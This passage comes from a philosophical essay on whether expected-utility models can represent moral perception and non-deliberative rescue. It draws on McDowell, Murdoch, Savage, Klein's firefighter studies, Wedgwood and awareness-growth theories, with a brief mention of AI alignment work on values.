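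The table applies this approach to the pond, with a floating hat as a second case.

| What is in the pond | Property that motivates her | Go straight in | Take off the coat first | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drowning child | Gets there without delay | Has it | Lacks it | Go straight in |
| A floating hat | Keeps the coat dry | Lacks it | Has it | Take off the coat first |

With the child in the pond, the woman can still take off her coat. In the model, she doesn't because doing so lacks the only property that motivates her, avoiding delay. A second woman, for whom the child's life merely outweighed the coat, would be motivated by both avoiding delay and protecting the coat, but would rank avoiding delay higher. She would make the same choice as the first woman in both rows, so the model represents a difference in motive that their choices here don't reveal. It can also distinguish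 Smith, who is motivated by "is my duty", from a friend, who is motivated by "cheers her up".

These models are the best formal attempt to represent silencing, but in their basic form they contain no probabilities. "Without delay" is therefore all or nothing, and a modeller would have to add something to represent a woman who accepts some risks and not others. Modellers also need a general rule for which properties motivate her, such as "when a life is in immediate danger, property doesn't matter". Without such a rule, the emptiness problem returns.

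The models also still compare options. The coat plays no part in the woman's ranking, but the ranking places an option that reaches the child without delay above one that doesn't. If going straight in was the only thing that occurred to her, the models could describe her motive correctly and still conflict with premise (2) on a mentalistic interpretation. They also start from the assumption that the drowning child makes her coat irrelevant, which McDowell's account of judgement would have to explain.

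### Doubts about silencing

Some philosophers think silencing would make people worse. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore, who holds that the wife's danger should drive everything else from her husband's mind. Raja Halwani answers that this "sounds terrible". He thinks the husband can act on the thought that his wife is drowning, but that it should not silence all his other thoughts. The husband should still notice if his boat is about to run over another swimmer.

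McDowell can accept this example because he doesn't claim that one urgent need silences every other consideration. Danger to another swimmer can remain a reason when concern about a wet coat has been silenced. Nor does he claim that a virtuous person stops noticing things.

McDowell's view is harder to accept when the silenced consideration is the rescuer's own life. If the bystander dies on the track, she loses something she had every reason to keep, and it seems strange to deny that this was a reason to stay on the platform. A defender could use White's distinction between wanting and choosing. The bystander has good reason to hope she survives, but it doesn't follow that she has a reason not to jump. However, the public role of White's official explains why friendship must not affect the decision, and an ordinary passenger has no such role.

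Whether the danger is silenced also seems to depend on the odds. The danger to the bystander is perhaps no reason to hold back if she has a nine in ten chance of saving the man, but it surely is one if her chance is one in a hundred. Something must determine where the danger starts to count, and the obvious candidate is how large it is compared with the good she can do. Making that comparison looks like weighing. Kroneberg's finding that perceived risk made people less likely to hide Jews also suggests that they weighed the danger.

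A defender of McDowell could say that when the chance of saving him is one in a hundred, she doesn't weigh anything and simply sees that she can't help. That is plausible for a hopeless rescue. But at one in three she might well save him, and if she stays on the platform, it is hard to explain why without saying that the danger to her own life counted against jumping.

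## Judgement that comes before the options are set

The danger to the bystander could count against jumping only after she had noticed the man on the track and thought of going down to him. An expected-utility model begins later, once the modeller has listed her options and their possible outcomes. If acting ethically here consists mostly of noticing the man and seeing what he needs, a model could rank her options correctly and still leave out most of what she did well.

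### Savage's small worlds

Savage knew that someone has to set up the problem before the formula can apply. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he contrasts two proverbs. A person who took "look before you leap" literally would consider every plan open to her for the rest of her life and every state the world might be in, then choose the best plan. Savage thought this ridiculous, because nobody could plan even a picnic that way. A person who follows "cross that bridge when you come to it" takes up simpler problems one at a time. Savage called the simplified setting of such a problem a "small world", in which each state stands for many ways the larger world might be.

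In Savage's best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. The formula can rank these three acts. But a cook who has never thought of the saucer will compare only two, and his calculation won't show that a better option is missing. Savage admitted that he couldn't state criteria for selecting a small world, and suspected that it was "a matter of judgment and experience".

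The subway example is also a small world, with two acts and two states. The bystander had to do several things before that small world could describe her own view of her situation.

| What she had to do | How she might have failed | What her own list would then lack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the man | She was looking at her phone | Everything |
| See that he was in danger | She took him for a track worker | The outcome in which he dies |
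| See that she could help | She assumed that only staff could reach him | Jumping, as something she could do |

In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when two actors in the room ignored it. Afterwards, people who had kept quiet said they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. A modeller who gave them the options "report the fire" and "keep writing" would conclude that they cared little about their own safety. Some of them may have suspected a fire and kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, but the others, if they were telling the truth, never considered "report the fire" as an option.

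Darley and Daniel Batson found something similar in 1973, when they sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% helped, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. Darley and Batson thought some of the late students never saw the scene as calling for a decision. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had been torn between the man and the experimenter waiting for them. An expected-utility model describes the torn students well, because they had two options in mind, but it poorly describes what went on in those who saw nothing to decide.

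### Murdoch's mother-in-law

The philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that moral philosophers paid too much attention to the moment of choice. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but common, noisy and childish, though she is always polite to her. Murdoch adds that the younger woman may since have emigrated or died, to rule out any change in how she is treated. The mother-in-law then reflects that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and refreshingly simple.

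Her outward conduct never changes, but Murdoch thinks she has done something morally important. Murdoch calls this attention, a term she takes from Simone Weil, by which she means a just and loving look at a particular person. People attend well or badly all the time, so by the moment of choice, Murdoch writes, "most of the business of choosing is already over." She even says that someone who attended properly would have no choices, and that we should aim for this condition. A rescuer who says "I had no choice" might then mean that once she saw the man clearly, only one response made sense.

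A strict behavioural interpretation can't represent the mother-in-law's change if it is based only on what she does. A defender could reply that she would now choose differently in some possible situation, for instance if her daughter-in-law asked to move in. A model could represent this as a higher utility for living together. But the new utility would represent only the result of her looking again, which Murdoch considers an achievement in itself.

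The example also has a weakness, because Murdoch stipulates that the mother-in-law is looking justly. The mother-in-law might instead have talked herself into a flattering picture of her daughter-in-law because she wanted peace in the family, and this might feel the same to her as seeing more clearly. In real cases, we need some other way to tell whether a person's new view is more accurate or only kinder.

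In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), David Wiggins observes that situations don't come labelled with the human concerns they involve. Someone may want an interesting holiday without yet knowing what would count as one, so she has to find a good specification of what she wants as well as the means to it. Following Aristotle, Wiggins calls the capacity she needs "situational appreciation". For Wiggins, the wisest person brings as many relevant concerns to bear on a situation as its importance warrants.

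On this view, the modeller can't always fix the utilities before the options, because thinking about an option may show the agent what she cares about. The bystander may want to help, see the gap beneath the platform, and only then realise that getting the man into it would be enough. Wiggins's account supports the claim that appreciation comes before ranking, but it doesn't support premise (2), because the people he describes are deliberating.

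### Why McDowell thinks virtue has no rulebook

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that virtue is a kind of perception. His example is kindness, which requires more than gentleness. A teacher who is about to announce a prize may know that the result will upset one pupil, but another pupil has earned it. To be kind in the right way, she must also see when someone's rights matter more than someone's feelings. McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without the others, and that all of them belong to a single sensitivity to what situations require. His argument that nobody could write this sensitivity down runs roughly as follows:

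1. A kind person reliably does what kindness requires, and does it because the situation requires it.
2. So she must recognise the requirement each time.
3. If general principles could capture what she knows, she could deduce what to do from a principle and a plain description of the situation.
4. No reasonably adult moral outlook fits into such principles. However subtle the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong, and not always because she has changed her mind.
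5. So she recognises what is required by a capacity more like perception than deduction.

The argument depends mostly on (4), and McDowell offers little direct argument for it beyond its plausibility and Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. The rule "go to anyone who has fallen on the track", for example, needs an exception for when the train is too close, another for when a trained worker is nearer, and so on. An opponent could reply that each failure shows only that the rule needs another clause. McDowell sees no reason to expect the clauses to end, but he hasn't proved that they don't.

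McDowell attacks the assumption that consistent conduct must come from following a rule. In an example from Wittgenstein, a pupil learns to add 2, correctly writes the series up to 1,000, and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. Everything he had written up to 1,000 was compatible with continuing this way. So even in arithmetic, McDowell argues, we have no grounds for picturing the pupil's understanding as a mechanism that guarantees the next step. If we don't need that picture in arithmetic, we shouldn't demand a formula before we call a kind person consistent.

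McDowell also objects to separating ends from means too sharply. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Engaged Intellect*, he rejects a "blueprint" view of deliberation, in which a person first has a correct picture of the goal and then finds the best way to reach it. McDowell sees a good life as a way of living, not a final state. A model that fixes utilities first and then ranks acts closely resembles the blueprint view, although a modeller can reduce the resemblance by including the acts themselves in the outcomes.

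### Consistency without a rule

McDowell's point about consistency is useful to a defender of the models. The representation theorems require preferences to meet the axioms, but they don't require a rule that generates those preferences. A fluent speaker can reliably tell which sentences are grammatical without being able to state the grammar. In the same way, a kind person's preferences could satisfy every axiom. A utility function would then represent them, even if nobody could describe that function more briefly than by listing her preferences.

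This is a good answer to the claim that uncodifiability makes an expected-utility model impossible. However, being consistent in McDowell's sense means going on in what people who share the outlook would see as the same way, which is different from satisfying the axioms. A kind person might treat like cases alike and still make the Allais choices, which violate the independence axiom.

Uncodifiability also makes new cases hard to predict. Suppose a modeller has watched a woman help twenty people who had fallen in the street, and gives a high utility to "a fallen person helped up". The twenty-first is a proud old man who is slowly getting to his feet, and she looks away because he would hate to be seen needing help. The modeller can add "pride spared" to the outcomes afterwards, but could have predicted that she would look away only by seeing what she saw in the old man. This is a bigger problem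 for someone trying to predict one person's response to an unfamiliar emergency than for an economist with records of thousands of similar choices, who can mostly ignore it.

### The fire chief who made no decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein began studying firefighters for the US Army in 1985. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) describes his first interview, in which a fire chief told him the conversation would be short because "I don't make decisions."

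*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports interviews with 26 commanders who had 23 years of experience on average. Each commander first told the whole story of one difficult, non-routine incident, usually from the past year. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline. For each decision point, meaning a moment when he could have done something else, they asked which options he had identified, which he had chosen and why.

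The interviews covered 156 decision points. Fewer than 12% showed any evidence that the commander had compared two or more options side by side. At more than 80%, he recognised the situation as a familiar type and identified a typical response to it.

The interviewers asked about calculation and comparison first, and looked for other descriptions only when the commanders reported neither, so they were not steering the commanders towards this result. But the evidence depends on memory and introspection, which Klein and colleagues call an indirect measure with its own biases, and it can't rule out a comparison that the commanders didn't notice. The researchers found that commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing from a set of alternatives. When the researchers asked what else the commanders could have done, they had to infer most of the alternatives themselves, much as a modeller adds "stay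 on the platform" to the bystander's options.

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. Its central claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider. In its fuller form, the model has four steps:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, so he knows what to expect, which cues matter, what he can achieve and what people usually do.
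2. He imagines carrying out the usual action.
3. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the action, or drops it and imagines another.
4. He acts as soon as he finds something that should work.

Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a lieutenant whose crew had to rescue a barely conscious woman who had fallen or jumped from a motorway bridge and was lying across the supports of a road sign. He imagined using one kind of harness, saw that they couldn't fasten it safely with her in that position, and rejected it. A second device had the same problem. He then imagined sliding a firefighter's belt under her, saw no difficulty, and gave the order. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, but a firefighter on the ladder below caught her.

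The lieutenant tested each of three devices against what the rescue required, without ranking them against each other. An expected-utility model that listed all three could still represent his choice if the belt had the highest expected utility. But if the devices had come to mind in a different order, he might have stopped at another one that seemed good enough, whereas the model's ranking doesn't depend on the order.

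This is some of the best evidence that skilled people can act well in emergencies without comparing options, but it supports premise (2) only in part. The lieutenant was deliberating, since he was thinking to settle what to do. Only a commander who recognises the situation and acts straight away fits the definition of non-deliberative action. The commanders were also deciding how to fight a fire or reach a victim, because their job already required them to help, whereas the bystander's jump settles whether to help at all.

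### When quick perception can be trusted

Klein never claimed that recognition is always right, and in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (1995), a talk to wildland firefighters, he said his model could also help explain bad decisions. He later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, to find out when they agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they name two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn these regularities from good feedback. Fires and chess positions meet the first condition much better than share prices do. They warn that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

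Bad feedback can strengthen a mistake. In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed to have a gift for telling which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

The bystander may meet the conditions for one part of her judgement but not another. Most people have read pain and fear in other people's faces all their lives, and they often learn quickly whether they were right. So she has good reason to trust her sense that the man is in trouble. But she has probably never had to judge whether she could lift a man off a track before a train arrived, so her confidence about that is much less reliable.

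Some rescuers die because they see correctly that someone needs help but miss the feature of the situation that should decide how to give it. For example, a worker sees a workmate collapsed at the bottom of a tank and climbs in to get him, without realising that the air has no oxygen. In 1986, the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health estimated that would-be rescuers accounted for more than 60% of deaths in confined spaces.

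Prejudice can also shape what people see. In 2002, Joshua Correll and his colleagues had people play a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. When the players had to respond very quickly, they were more likely to shoot an unarmed Black man than an unarmed white man. A player who makes this mistake may be as sure of what he saw as McDowell's kind person is. McDowell can say that the player doesn't see the situation correctly and so lacks the virtue. That reply is consistent, but it gives the player no way to find out that he is wrong, which is one reason to want rules, second opinions or explicit comparisons as a check on perception.

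### Ranking acts by how virtuous they are

Some theorists accept that virtue matters in the way McDowell thinks and try to build it into the theory. Wedgwood, in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, keeps the probability-weighted sum but applies it to the virtues of acts instead of the value of whole outcomes. An act can be more or less just, beneficent or prudent, and how just it is may depend on facts that the agent doesn't know. For convenience, Wedgwood measures how far each act falls short of the best available act in each respect, which gives its degree of vice. The expected overall vice of an act A is

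OV(A) = Σᵢ Σ_w αᵢ × Vᵢ(A, w) × P(w | A)

where Vᵢ(A, w) is the degree of vice i that A has if the world is w, P(w | A) is the probability of w given that she does A, and αᵢ is the weight of that vice. The agent has most reason to do the act with the lowest total.

In the subway example, the two vices that matter are failing to help and being imprudent. Let each reach 10 at worst and have a weight of 1.

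| | Enough time (0.9) | Too little time (0.1) | Expected vice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0 | 10 for imprudence | 1 |
| Stay | 10 for failing to help | 0 | 9 |

Jumping is better when α × (1 − p) is less than p, where p is the chance of having enough time and α is the weight given to prudence. Someone who gives prudence a weight of 1 should jump if p is above one half, and someone who gives it a weight of 3 should jump only if p is above three quarters. Wedgwood allows people to weigh prudence differently within limits, so a hero may care less about it than others do, but nobody may reasonably ignore it. Staying on the platform is morally wrong only if no reasonable set of weights would make it the best act. On this view, a rescue can be admirable without being a duty.

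The theory helps less with the problems McDowell raises. It treats the danger to the bystander as outweighed rather than silenced, though Wedgwood accepts that a consideration sometimes provides no reason at all. It can also give the same score to a woman who jumps for the man's sake and one who jumps for a medal, because the version Wedgwood prefers evaluates the act and not the disposition behind it. Finally, it takes the available acts as given, but someone still has to see that jumping is possible and that staying would be a failure to help.

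Related arguments appear in work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a utility function represents what people prefer but not why, and that people cannot always trade one value off against another, as such a function requires. The paper proposes a model in which people first evaluate options by concepts such as helpfulness, but this model also starts from given options. *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, argues that a virtuous agent promotes kindness only in kind ways, instead of treating it as a quantity to maximise by any means. But the essay writes this rule as a sum of two utilities, one for the kindness of the act and a more tightly limited one for the kindness expected later, and acknowledges in a note that such agents can be described as maximising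 expected utility.

### Adding what she had not thought of

Economists have also tried to model how a list of options and states grows. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) call their theory of growing awareness "reverse Bayesianism". In it, a person who becomes aware of a new state scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which a person who rules out a state scales up the probabilities of the remaining ones in proportion.

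Suppose the bystander is about to jump when she notices the electric rail beside the man. She had not considered that she might touch it and kill them both. If she gives that outcome a probability of 0.2, the outcomes she had already considered must share the remaining 0.8 in their old ratio of nine to one.

| State | Before she notices the rail | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, no contact with the rail | 0.9 | 0.72 |
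| Too little time, no contact with the rail | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Contact with the rail | Not considered | 0.2 |

The expected utility of jumping falls from 0.9 to 0.72, so she should now jump only if x, the utility of watching the man die, is below 0.72. She can use the theory to get from the old model to the new one, but she has to supply the 0.2 herself. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a person allow for surprises by giving some probability to outcomes she can't yet describe. That might make her more cautious on an unfamiliar platform, but it wouldn't make her look at the rail.

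Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that the old ratios should sometimes change too. Suppose the bystander realises that some trains pass through this station without stopping. This possibility is new to her, and it also makes it less likely that she has enough time. She has to judge how it bears on the old possibilities, and she would be wrong to keep the ratio at nine to one. Even with a better rule for revising her probabilities, we would still need to explain why a track worker sees the electric rail at once and a tourist may not see it at all.
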